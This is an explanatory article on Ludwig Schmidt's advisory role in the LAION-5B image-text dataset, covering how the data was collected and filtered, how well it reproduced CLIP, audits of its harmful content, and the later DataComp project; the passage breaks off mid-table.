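# Ludwig Schmidt, LAION-5B and open large-scale datasets

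## Who Ludwig Schmidt is and what he contributed to LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public index of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit that grew out of a volunteer network, released it in 2022 for researchers who wanted to train large image models and had no data of that size. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of the index. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

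Ludwig Schmidt is a computer scientist at Stanford University. He was at the University of Washington when he co-wrote *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the sixteen-author paper that describes the dataset. University biographies credit his research group with creating LAION-5B, but the authors' own account of their contributions describes a smaller role for him, as an adviser.

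### Image-text pairs and CLIP

An image-text pair is an image, or a link to one, together with text that should describe it. The web holds billions of these pairs because people who build web pages often supply alt-text, which is shown when an image fails to load or read aloud to blind visitors by screen-reader software. Alt-text is often junk, but it's free, whereas ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's plain-language introduction to its model of that name.

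CLIP learns from pairs instead of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million of them. It has two halves. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other turns a text into a list of the same length, and each list is called an embedding. Cosine similarity is a score for how closely two embeddings u and v point in the same direction:

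cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In each training step, the model receives a batch of N image-text pairs, which gives N² combinations of image and text. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared about a billion combinations.

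Sorting photos of dogs from photos of cats then takes no further training. Someone writes two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the one whose embedding is closer to the photo's. In a made-up example with embeddings of two numbers (real ones have hundreds), the photo is (0.8, 0.6), the dog caption is (0.6, 0.8) and the cat caption is (0.96, −0.28). All three have length 1, so the cosine between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. This gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the dog and 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60 for the cat, so the answer is dog. This method, called zero-shot classification, sorts images by comparing them with written class names, without labelled examples of those classes. The wording of the captions matters, since "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has both.

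Radford and colleagues' CLIP model raised the best zero-shot score on ImageNet from 11.5% to 76.2%. That matched a well-known older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, none of which CLIP had used.

OpenAI released the CLIP model but not the image-text pairs used to train it. In the model card, available on the AI model and dataset hosting site Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it "will not be releasing the dataset." Outsiders could run CLIP and test its answers, but they couldn't look up what it had been trained on, retrain it with part of the data removed, or find out whether the data or the training method deserved the credit. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues firmly credited the data, and their slides give CLIP's main contribution as "Data!"

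Radford and colleagues outlined how they built the dataset but didn't release the pairs. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The public substitutes were much smaller. The largest, a collection of 100 million Flickr items called YFCC100M, shrank to 15 million when Radford's team kept only images with a natural-language title or description in English. OpenAI was still one of the more open labs. Schuhmann and colleagues complained that later projects released neither data nor models, and that work on image-text models had therefore become concentrated in a few industrial labs.

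### How LAION started

LAION stands for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network. When The Japan Times (2023) profiled its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, the only sign of the organisation at his house outside Hamburg was the word "LAION" in pencil on the mailbox. Schuhmann teaches physics and computer science at a high school. He told devmio, a website for software developers, that he takes no pay for LAION.

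Schuhmann says the project began in early 2021, when OpenAI showed the first version of DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions. He went onto Discord, a chat service, and asked what it would take to build an open equivalent. Programmers there already had code but lacked data. He suggested Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and wrote a script that pulled out images with their alt-text and used CLIP to check whether the two matched. Another volunteer, who turned out to be 15, wrote a server to hand out small jobs to many machines at once. The first version stored its results on Google Drive, which Schuhmann calls a complete disaster, but it still produced 3 million pairs within a few weeks. People began lending spare computers, and after three months the group had 413 million pairs, which made up LAION-400M. The volunteers set up a formal association with a bank account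 only after that.

Schuhmann and colleagues name two sponsors for LAION-5B: Hugging Face and Stability AI, the start-up behind Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann told devmio that most of the support was computing capacity. He rejects the charge that LAION is a satellite of Stability AI, saying the company got involved when the dataset was almost finished, though elsewhere in the same interview he says it was just under 70 percent complete at that point. The ties were still close. The Allen School (2023), the University of Washington's computer science school, lists two of the paper's co-authors, Richard Vencu and Katherine Crowson, as Stability AI staff and a third, Ross Wightman, as a developer at Hugging Face.

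Public money paid for the experiments. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing funded time on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, where the authors trained models to test the data. Schuhmann credits this to Jenia Jitsev, a founding member of LAION who runs a lab there. Helmholtz's *JSC Researchers Receive Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2022*, a notice from the research association that Jülich belongs to, names Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti, also of Jülich, as co-founders and co-leaders of LAION, so Schuhmann, a teacher, was working with professional scientists.

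### Schmidt's part in the paper

Schmidt's name comes last of the sixteen on the paper's first page. In machine learning the last place usually goes to the senior researcher who directed the work, and a reader who knows that convention will get the wrong idea here. The order isn't even stable: the conference that published the paper lists Jitsev last and Schmidt third from the end. Symbols beside the names mark seven people as equal senior contributors, and Schmidt is one of them. At the end of the appendix Schuhmann and colleagues say what each person did. These are the entries for the seven:

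| Senior contributor | Credited work |
|---|---|
| Christoph Schuhmann | Led the project; built prototypes of most components, including the CLIP filter and the safety and watermark models |
| Romain Beaumont | Advised on scaling the Common Crawl filtering; built and ran the pipeline that removed duplicates, downloaded images, computed embeddings and added safety tags |
| Richard Vencu | Designed the system architecture; improved the download script; set up the cloud infrastructure and the filtering on graphics processors |
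| Cade Gordon | Ran the watermark detection; trained CLIP models on JUWELS Booster; led the writing of the paper |
| Robert Kaczmarczyk | Ran DALL-E training; annotated samples; coordinated, supervised and revised the manuscript |
| Jenia Jitsev | Organised the science; planned experiments; obtained computing and storage; worked on the manuscript and its ethical content; supervised generally |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Gave advice on experiment design, scaling, ethical and social content, and writing |

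Of the seven entries, only Schmidt's consists entirely of advice. Other people led and ran the collection. Schuhmann built the safety model, Beaumont ran the tagging, and Patrick Schramowski, a doctoral student at TU Darmstadt, helped tag inappropriate images and wrote the passages on ethics. Nothing in the list connects Schmidt with building or operating the filters, but he did advise on the ethical content and is a named author of the paper.

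Schmidt was not among the nine authors on the earlier LAION-400M paper. The only other LAION-5B author who gives the University of Washington as an affiliation is Mitchell Wortsman, then a PhD student. He is credited in the list of contributions with experiments on robustness and the first version of some important training software. Any hands-on work by Schmidt's group was mostly done by Wortsman.

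Later biographies describe his role less precisely. Stanford University's *Ludwig Schmidt*, his current faculty profile, credits his group with "creating" LAION-5B, along with OpenCLIP (the training software) and DCLM (a later text dataset). The word is fair for OpenCLIP but a stretch for LAION-5B. Schmidt described the dataset better at the time, when he told the Allen School it was "a grassroots community effort." The record lists him as an adviser, though one line in an appendix can't show how much his advice changed the work. Good advice on which experiment to run can matter a lot.

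### From ImageNet to OpenCLIP

Before working on image-text data, Schmidt studied why image classifiers with excellent test scores do worse on new photos. He completed his PhD at MIT in 2018, then held a postdoctoral position at UC Berkeley and a visiting position at Toyota Research, according to *Ludwig Schmidt*, the University of Washington page that announced his arrival.

At Berkeley, Schmidt was one of four researchers who built a second test set for ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how they followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew photos from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and collected 10,000 new images, now known as ImageNet-V2. Every model did worse on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's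 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, a loss the researchers equate with about five years of progress.

The obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test. If so, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have fallen furthest. They fell slightly less. The ranking hardly changed, and the scores followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

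Each point a model gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one, which is hard to explain by tuning to the old test alone. Random error, about one point either way, was also too small to explain the gap, which left the choice of photos. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost exactly to their old levels. Small choices about which images to keep had changed the results by more than ten points.

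A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later is called a distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, with Schmidt as last author, went looking for anything that helped against it. They put 204 models through 213 test conditions. They also fixed a flaw in how people measured robustness. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is ahead on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. So they defined "effective robustness" as

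ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted-test accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model with the same standard score. A model with no special robustness gets zero.

Most of them got roughly that. Training against artificial noise, blur or deliberate tampering rarely helped with unaltered photos from a new source. Only larger and more varied training sets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. A model trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million images from Google scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues saw diminishing returns from more data and expected the field to need new algorithms.

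Within a year, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the same seven natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2, and found that it shrank the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. They couldn't tell whether this was because of the size and variety of the 400 million image-text pairs, learning from language, or the zero-shot method. When they fitted CLIP to ImageNet's labels, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. To test these explanations separately, researchers had to train CLIP-like models on data they could inspect and change. Researchers outside OpenAI needed both code and image-text pairs to do that.

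OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP's training software, came first, in July 2021. It had thirteen authors, with Schmidt again listed last. Five of them had written the 2020 robustness study with a sixth author, Benjamin Recht. Schuhmann and colleagues credit Wortsman and Gabriel Ilharco with creating the first version of OpenCLIP. In Hugging Face's *OpenCLIP*, a copy of the project's introduction, the developers say they want to study properties such as robustness to distribution shift. They also say that models trained with their code match the accuracy of OpenAI's models when both learn from the same dataset. That showed the code was sound, but it couldn't replace the missing pairs.

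The LAION-5B team adapted OpenCLIP to run on JUWELS Booster and used it to test whether LAION's image-text pairs could replace OpenAI's data. Schmidt, Wortsman, Gordon and Wightman co-authored both OpenCLIP and LAION-5B, and this overlap is the clearest link between Schmidt's earlier research and the dataset. Schmidt made the connection himself in a workshop talk, *A data-centric view on reliable generalization*, which he subtitled "From ImageNet to LAION-5B & DataComp", after LAION-5B and a later dataset project.

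### The award and his present posts

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave LAION-5B one of its two Outstanding Datasets and Benchmarks Paper awards in 2022. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022) cited the earlier lack of any open dataset of this size, the reproduction of models such as CLIP, and the tools for searching the data and flagging toxic content. Their citation follows the paper's abstract almost line by line, so it shows that the field valued the dataset but adds little independent assessment.

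Schmidt has since left Washington and is now an assistant professor at Stanford. Stanford Data Science's *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt* describes the post as a joint appointment with the Computer Science Department, and his Stanford profile lists courses for 2026–27. He also works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; the biography for his May 2026 talk, *Data for training and evaluating agents*, calls him a member of the technical staff there. Stanford University's *How Stanford researchers design reliable, human-focused AI systems* adds a technical staff post at LAION, which the May 2026 biography does not mention.

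## How LAION-5B was collected and tested

Schuhmann and colleagues used software for nearly all of the filtering because nobody can check billions of image-text pairs by hand. They started with about 50 billion images on the web and ended with 5.85 billion pairs. To test the dataset's quality, they trained CLIP models on parts of LAION's data and compared them with OpenAI's.

### From web pages to image-text pairs

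Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month, and recent snapshots each cover around 3 billion pages. The LAION team worked from the metadata files that come with a snapshot. A script searched these files for image tags, the HTML code that places a picture on a page, and saved the link and caption of every image that had alt-text.

This step already skewed the sample, because many images have no alt-text. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), a critical audit of LAION-400M, cites research that found only about half of images had alt-text, even on reputable, busy websites. In another study, 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets had alt-text. Online shops are probably over-represented, because they have a commercial reason to write captions that search engines can index, and social media posts are probably rare.

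A program called CLD3 then sorted the captions into English, another language, or no clear language. After that came the downloading. About 300 small rented computers fetched the images in batches of 10,000 links, and each batch took 10 to 15 minutes. In LAION's release post, Romain Beaumont (2022) adds that the team drew each batch at random from the links waiting in a database, so that no single website got a flood of requests. The time this needs is easy to work out:

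50 billion links ÷ 10,000 = 5 million batches

5 million batches ÷ 300 machines ≈ 16,700 batches per machine

16,700 batches × 10 to 15 minutes ≈ 115 to 175 days

The datasheet in *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, the paper's published supplement, dates the filtering to between September 2021 and January 2022. That is at most 153 days, which is enough if batches took 13 minutes or less on average. Each machine had 1 GB of memory, less than an ordinary phone, and the download required patience and a decent budget but not a big company's data centre.

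The software dropped captions of fewer than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and images so large that they might crash the system. It also dropped repeated links. It didn't compare the pictures themselves, so the same photo at two addresses could appear in the dataset twice.

The team then filtered the pairs by how well each caption matched its image, which removed about 90% of the 50 billion images. For English captions, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, turned the image and caption into embeddings, and the software kept the pair if their cosine similarity was at least 0.28. For all other captions, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. The team picked both thresholds by looking at test results, and both were less strict than the 0.3 used for LAION-400M. The team also screened for illegal content and gave the remaining pairs safety tags.

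### What LAION released

The 5.85 billion pairs come in three parts:

- 2.32 billion have English captions (LAION-2B-en).
- 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages, led by Russian (10.6%), French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each) and Chinese (6.3%).
- 1.27 billion have no clear language. Many of these captions are names of products or places, though one example that the authors print is a perfectly English headline about a pop singer's break-up.

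Most of the pictures are small. In the English part, the median width is 340 pixels, and only 76 million images, about 3%, exceed 1,024 pixels in both directions. The median English caption has 54 characters. The four random English examples in the paper are a spiral notebook, a decal for a BMW, a Christian advice book and a grinding tool, and all look like shop listings.

LAION distributes links to images, not the images themselves. Each entry also includes a caption, the image's width and height, the similarity score, and estimates of whether the image has a watermark or is unsafe. Users have to download the images themselves, which takes ten machines about a week. LAION released its metadata under a permissive licence, but the images remain under their owners' copyright. It also released 9 terabytes of image embeddings, which remain available even if an image goes offline.

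Distributing links gives people in the photos a little control. If a website deletes a picture, nobody can download it through LAION-5B, although researchers may still have copies. But the dataset also shrinks as links die, because the datasheet doesn't guarantee that the images will stay online and LAION kept no archive. When Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues downloaded the English research version of Re-LAION-5B for *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), about 30% of the links were dead, which left 1.4 billion pairs. Two teams that download LAION-5B three years apart will train on different data, which makes their work harder to reproduce, even though the dataset was meant to make research reproducible.

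### Where the filter fails

The similarity filter tests only whether a caption matches a picture according to CLIP, not whether the caption is true, useful or decent. Schuhmann and colleagues accept a criticism from Birhane and colleagues, who showed examples in which a malicious caption scored higher than a harmless one for the same image.

Suppose two websites host the same photo of a woman at work. One caption describes her job and scores 0.27, and the other insults her in sexist terms and scores 0.29. With these made-up scores, the filter would discard the first caption and keep the second.

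A filter that measures only how well a caption matches its picture cannot remove pornography, because an explicit caption can match an explicit picture very well. Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for "Latina" and got 37,769 entries. In 28% of them, the caption or link also contained a term from a short list of mostly sexual words. The list included "hot" and "adult", so it must have caught some innocent entries too.

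LAION-5B was meant to be an open substitute for OpenAI's training data, but LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to filter the image-text pairs. The filter removed pairs with low CLIP scores, whether the caption was poor or CLIP had learned little about the subject. CLIP's biases are hard to measure because OpenAI never released its training pairs, so outsiders can't check where those gaps are.

The team also filtered with a weak version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. Schuhmann and colleagues say the larger models weren't available when they began, and they expected that filtering with one of these, ViT-L/14, would give cleaner data. It would also have taken more processor time. On one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, ViT-B/32 handled 1,800 images a second and ViT-L/14 handled 312. For 50 billion images, that is about 320 processor-days with ViT-B/32 and 1,850 with ViT-L/14.

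### Did it reproduce CLIP?

The most direct test of the data was to train the models OpenAI had trained and see whether they did as well. ViT-L/14, OpenAI's largest type, has 428 million parameters, compared with 151 million for ViT-B/32, and cuts each image into smaller patches. Training it on LAION-400M took 88 hours on 400 A100 GPUs.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-V2 is the second test set that Schmidt helped to build. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet contains photos that paid workers took in their own homes. ImageNet-A consists of photos chosen because an older network misclassified them. The ImageNet-A figure for LAION-2B-en comes from *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study that Schmidt co-wrote.

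| Test (ViT-L/14) | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9 | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 59.6 | 63.3 |
| ObjectNet | 69.0 | 59.9 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 46.5 | 53.9 |

Open CLIP-type models have since surpassed these scores and now reach at least 80.3% on ImageNet, the score of a model with an L/14 image encoder that Nezhurina and colleagues released in June 2025. But coming within half a point of OpenAI's score with public data was an achievement in 2022, and it showed that CLIP didn't depend on anything found only in OpenAI's private collection.

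The paper's claim about robustness is less well supported. Schuhmann and colleagues conclude that, overall, models trained on LAION match OpenAI's originals under distribution shift. OpenAI's model and the LAION-2B-en model have almost equal ImageNet scores, so if they are equally robust, they should also score about equally on the shifted tests. They do on the four shifted tests in the main results table, where OpenAI's model averages 71.6% and LAION-2B-en averages 71.0%. But the results for a fifth test, ImageNet-A, are in the appendix, and including them changes the averages to 71.4% and 67.6%.

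Schmidt and his coauthors had no explanation for the ImageNet-A result. They point out that its photos were picked to fool one particular network, so a high score there may not mean much elsewhere. That's fair, but it doesn't explain the gaps on ObjectNet, whose photos weren't picked that way. The LAION-2B-en model trails there by 3.5 points and the LAION-400M model by 9.1. ObjectNet is arguably the cleanest of these tests, since its pictures didn't come from the web and are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

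The claim holds up better for the small ViT-B/32. Trained on LAION-2B-en, it scored higher than OpenAI's version on all four of the main distribution-shift tests, including by 4.5 points on ObjectNet, and lower only on ImageNet-A. It would have been accurate to say that the LAION models roughly match OpenAI's on most tests, but that the largest does much worse on two.

Sometimes the averages mislead in the other direction, by understating how well a LAION model does. On a collection of 35 tasks, LAION-2B-en's ViT-L/14 averages 54.6% against 55.7% for OpenAI's. A single task, grading eye disease from retinal scans, accounts for more than the whole gap. OpenAI's model scored 73.3% on it and the LAION model 21.1%. About 74% of the scans belong to one class, so a model can score well by favouring that class. Weighting all classes equally shrank the differences between LAION and OpenAI models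 on this task to 2.1 points or less. On the other 34 tasks, the LAION model is slightly ahead on average. It does especially well at recognising car models, with 92.6% against 77.9%, which is about what one would expect from a dataset with many sales listings.

To check whether the LAION models could have seen the test images during training, Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M for near-copies. They found near-copies of about 1% of ImageNet's test images, 3.8% of ImageNet-R's and 5.2% of ImageNet-Sketch's. Removing these images from the two most affected tests changed a larger model's accuracy by about a tenth of a point or less. The check was incomplete because the larger model was trained on LAION-2B-en, which may contain further copies. But an effect this small is unlikely to explain the 3.7-point lead on sketches.

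### More data helped only with longer training

LAION-2B-en has more than five times as many pairs as LAION-400M. To see what the extra data was worth, Schuhmann and colleagues varied both the dataset and the length of training, which they measured in images processed, counting repeats. These are their ImageNet scores, in per cent:

| Model | Images processed | LAION-80M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
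|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 3 billion | 51.9 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 billion | 56.5 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | not run | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | not run | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | not run | 73.9 | 75.4 |

At 13 billion images, the larger dataset gave ViT-L/14 almost nothing. At 34 billion it gave 1.5 points. By then a model trained on LAION-400M has gone through each pair more than 80 times, while one trained on LAION-2B-en has gone through each about 15 times and still has more to learn from them. (The 75.4% here and the 75.2% in the earlier table are for the same combination. Two identical runs by Cherti and colleagues differed by 0.4 points, so the discrepancy means nothing.)

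Pair for pair, OpenAI's data was better than LAION's for this task. OpenAI's model processed only about 13 billion images in training and reached 75.6% accuracy. After the same amount of training, LAION's ViT-L/14 reached 73% on either of the two LAION datasets. It matched OpenAI's result only with over five times as many pairs and more than two and a half times as much training.

Cherti and colleagues ran more of these comparisons and found that adding data helped less as the dataset grew. With 34 billion images processed, going from 80 million pairs to 400 million raised ViT-L/14's score by 9.1 points, and going on to 2 billion raised it by another 1.3. They also corrected the LAION-5B paper's description of LAION-400M as a subset of LAION-5B; it came from a separate run of a similar procedure. Training on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en gave nearly the same ImageNet score as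 LAION-400M (63.6% against 63.4%), so the comparison still holds.

### Scaling laws

The follow-up mainly aimed to measure how fast models improve as training grows. Jenia Jitsev led it, and Schmidt shared the senior role, advising on the study's design and direction and helping with writing and supervision. The training runs used about 1.06 million processor-hours. Anyone can download the data and code, but few people can afford to repeat the runs.

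Cherti and colleagues fitted a power law:

E = βC^α

E is the error rate, C is the total computation used in training, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. Since α is negative, error falls as computation rises, and it falls faster when α is more negative. For α = −0.11, ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.11) ≈ 0.78, a cut of 22%. Besides classification, they tested retrieval, which means finding the right picture for a caption among thousands, or the right caption for a picture. MS-COCO and Flickr30K are two standard retrieval tests.

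| Task | α, LAION | α, OpenAI | Error cut from 10× computation, LAION | Error cut from 10× computation, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Shifted ImageNet tests | −0.13 | −0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| MS-COCO retrieval | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

Models trained on OpenAI's data do better on classification, while those trained on LAION's do better on retrieval. OpenAI's lead is widest on the shifted tests, which counts against the claim of equal robustness because it implies that LAION models fall further behind as they grow. The scaling exponents are rough because OpenAI had released only three models of the matching type, but adding its models of an older design gave the same pattern.

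Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, and they have a good case. The models had the same design and nearly the same training recipe. The main difference was the number of pairs per training step, and changing that moved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. They guess that OpenAI's way of collecting pairs happened to suit ImageNet, while LAION's filter suited retrieval. The guess about retrieval makes sense, because retrieval tests rank pairs by cosine similarity, the same score LAION used to select its pairs. But they didn't test their explanation by filtering the same web pages in different ways.

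Nezhurina and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with many more measurements and much less repetition of data, and again found OpenAI's data better for classification and LAION's better for retrieval.

Cherti and colleagues also used the power law to estimate that a much larger model, ViT-G/14, would reach 80.5% on ImageNet after processing 34 billion images from LAION-2B-en. Within weeks, Wortsman (2023), in *Reaching 80% zero-shot accuracy with OpenCLIP*, reported 80.1% after about that much training. The comparison is imperfect because Wortsman skipped half of each image for most of the run to save computation, then averaged three versions of the model, the best of which had scored just under 79.5% alone. On ImageNet-A, ViT-G/14 scored 69.3%, below the 70.8% of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, whose image encoder is a sixth of the size.

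## The case for open web-scale data and how it has held up

LAION's image-text pairs produced models nearly as good as OpenAI's, but that alone doesn't justify publishing links to billions of other people's pictures. Schuhmann and colleagues give four reasons for doing it:

1. Closed datasets confine research to the few companies that own them.
2. Without the training data, outsiders can't find out why a model behaves as it does.
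3. Anyone can audit an open dataset.
4. Researchers can turn a flawed public dataset into better ones.

All sixteen authors signed this argument. Schmidt's own work bears on it mainly through two other papers, one on what makes CLIP robust and one on how to filter web data.

### Who gets to do the research

Researchers quickly put LAION's data to use. Schuhmann and colleagues already listed BLIP, which captions pictures, and MAGMA, which answers questions about them, as well as work on analysing faces and controlling invasive species. LAION also made two subsets of LAION-5B, one with 170 million high-resolution images and the other with 120 million images that a simple model rated as attractive. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on both subsets and LAION-2B-en, then released it to the public.

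Big companies benefited too. Google trained its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M. Schuhmann and colleagues count Imagen among the successes of their data, but also cite it when complaining about labs that release neither data nor models. Because open data also helps the firms with the most computers, it may not narrow the gap between them and everyone else by much.

A newcomer also needs processors, and the LAION-5B team had a publicly funded supercomputer. Even checking the data is expensive. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, had the resources to test only a sample of captions, and they point out that assembling such a dataset costs less than auditing and cleaning it. LAION-5B did open up the field, but mostly to groups that already had substantial computing power.

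### Explaining what a model does

CLIP lost much less accuracy than older models on unfamiliar kinds of photo, and Radford and colleagues couldn't tell why. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, with Schmidt as last author, tested five explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from captions, the use of written class names at test time, and CLIP's method of telling true image-caption pairs from false ones.

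To separate these, they needed photos that had both captions and class labels. ImageNet had only labels, but many of its photos came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an old release still listed their web addresses. The researchers started with 14.2 million addresses and kept the Flickr photos that belonged to ImageNet's standard training set. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. This text contained the class name in 94% of cases.

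Next they trained the same type of image network twice on the same photos, once with captions and once with ordinary labels. If captions made CLIP robust, the model trained with captions should have done better on the shifted tests than ordinary ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy, but it did about as well as they did.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching the captions of 15 million Flickr photos for class names, using those names as labels and discarding the rest of the text. A classifier trained this way, without a language model, came close to CLIP-style training in accuracy. Earlier studies had ruled out the number of images as the source of the robustness, because training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

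Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kind of images it was trained on. Captions help indirectly, because images that come with them don't need to be labelled, which makes it practical to train on a much wider range of images. In 2020 Schmidt and his co-authors had expected robustness to require new algorithms, but two years later he and two of those co-authors attributed CLIP's robustness to its training data.

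One weakness of the experiment is that its best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 76.2%, and captions might matter more in a stronger model.

This is good evidence for the value of data that researchers can examine in detail, but weaker evidence for publishing 5.85 billion pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that closed data makes proper investigation "very hard or even impossible." In this case it was very hard but possible, since Fang and colleagues explained a good deal about OpenAI's model without seeing OpenAI's data. Other questions remain unanswered, such as why models trained on OpenAI's pairs do better on ObjectNet.

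### What the auditors found

Birhane and colleagues began examining LAION-400M within weeks of its release in 2021. They typed ordinary words into LAION's search page, and "Asian", "aunty" and even "big" brought up pornography, including scenes of rape. Because the search software might have been partly responsible, they also counted words in the captions. Of 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 34.1% had a term from their list of mostly sexual words in the text or the accompanying link. For "nun", the share was 16.4% of 16,766 captions.

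LAION had estimated that under 1% of the dataset was unsafe, but its labels missed a lot of unsafe content. Of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" entries, LAION's software had labelled 164 as unsafe and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe. Some of those 9,327 were harmless, but surely not all. Schuhmann and colleagues say such findings prompted the better safety tags in LAION-5B.

The 2023 audit asked whether hateful text becomes more common as a dataset grows. Birhane and colleagues sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, and ran them through a program that scores text as hateful, targeted at a group, or aggressive. They called the result the Hate Content Rate:

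rate = 100 × (captions scoring above 0.5 on any of the three) ÷ (captions tested)

The share of such captions was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The headline increase of nearly 12% is cautious because it compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. Comparing the estimates themselves gives an increase of 15%, or about 5 more captions in every 10,000. LAION-2B-en has roughly 8 million such captions in total.

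The increase looks real, but the audit doesn't show that size caused it. A random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en would have about the same rate as the whole. LAION also used a looser similarity threshold for LAION-2B-en, which Birhane and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. The scoring program is crude, too. It gave a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants a hatefulness score of 0.902.

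Their more useful finding is that 6.25% of the pairs tagged as unsafe had captions that scored as hateful, compared with 0.24% of the pairs tagged as safe. LAION computed these tags from the images alone and tagged only about 3% of images as unsafe. At those rates, a user who removes every pair tagged as unsafe will still train on more than half of the hateful captions.

Birhane and colleagues are among the harshest critics of LAION's methods, yet they call open access "a crucial prerequisite for independent audit and evaluation." They couldn't have run either study on the private datasets at Google or OpenAI, which may have the same faults. Audits of LAION's data have also become more thorough. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels people across the entire dataset so that researchers can trace a model's biases to their source.

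The problem with auditing a public dataset is that people have already downloaded it by then. Researchers reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B more than a year after its release.

### DataComp and the search for better data

Schuhmann and colleagues called LAION-5B a starting point and "*not* a finished data product." The best test of that is *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), which Schmidt led. Participants in DataComp all get the same training code and computing budget and compete to choose the best data, whereas machine learning contests normally give everyone the same data and have them compete to build the best model.

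The team went back to Common Crawl and gathered 88 billion possible pairs from every snapshot between 2014 and 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. Safety filters cut this to 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion. A random 12.8 billion of these became CommonPool, the pool contestants choose from.

The contest has four sizes. A training run at the smallest takes four hours on one A100 processor, while the largest takes 81 hours on 512 of them. A student with one good machine can therefore take part at the smallest size, and the ranking of filters at small sizes roughly predicts the ranking at larger ones.

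Gadre and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments of their own. These are four of the results at the largest size, in per cent:

| Filter applied to CommonPool | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION's filter | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
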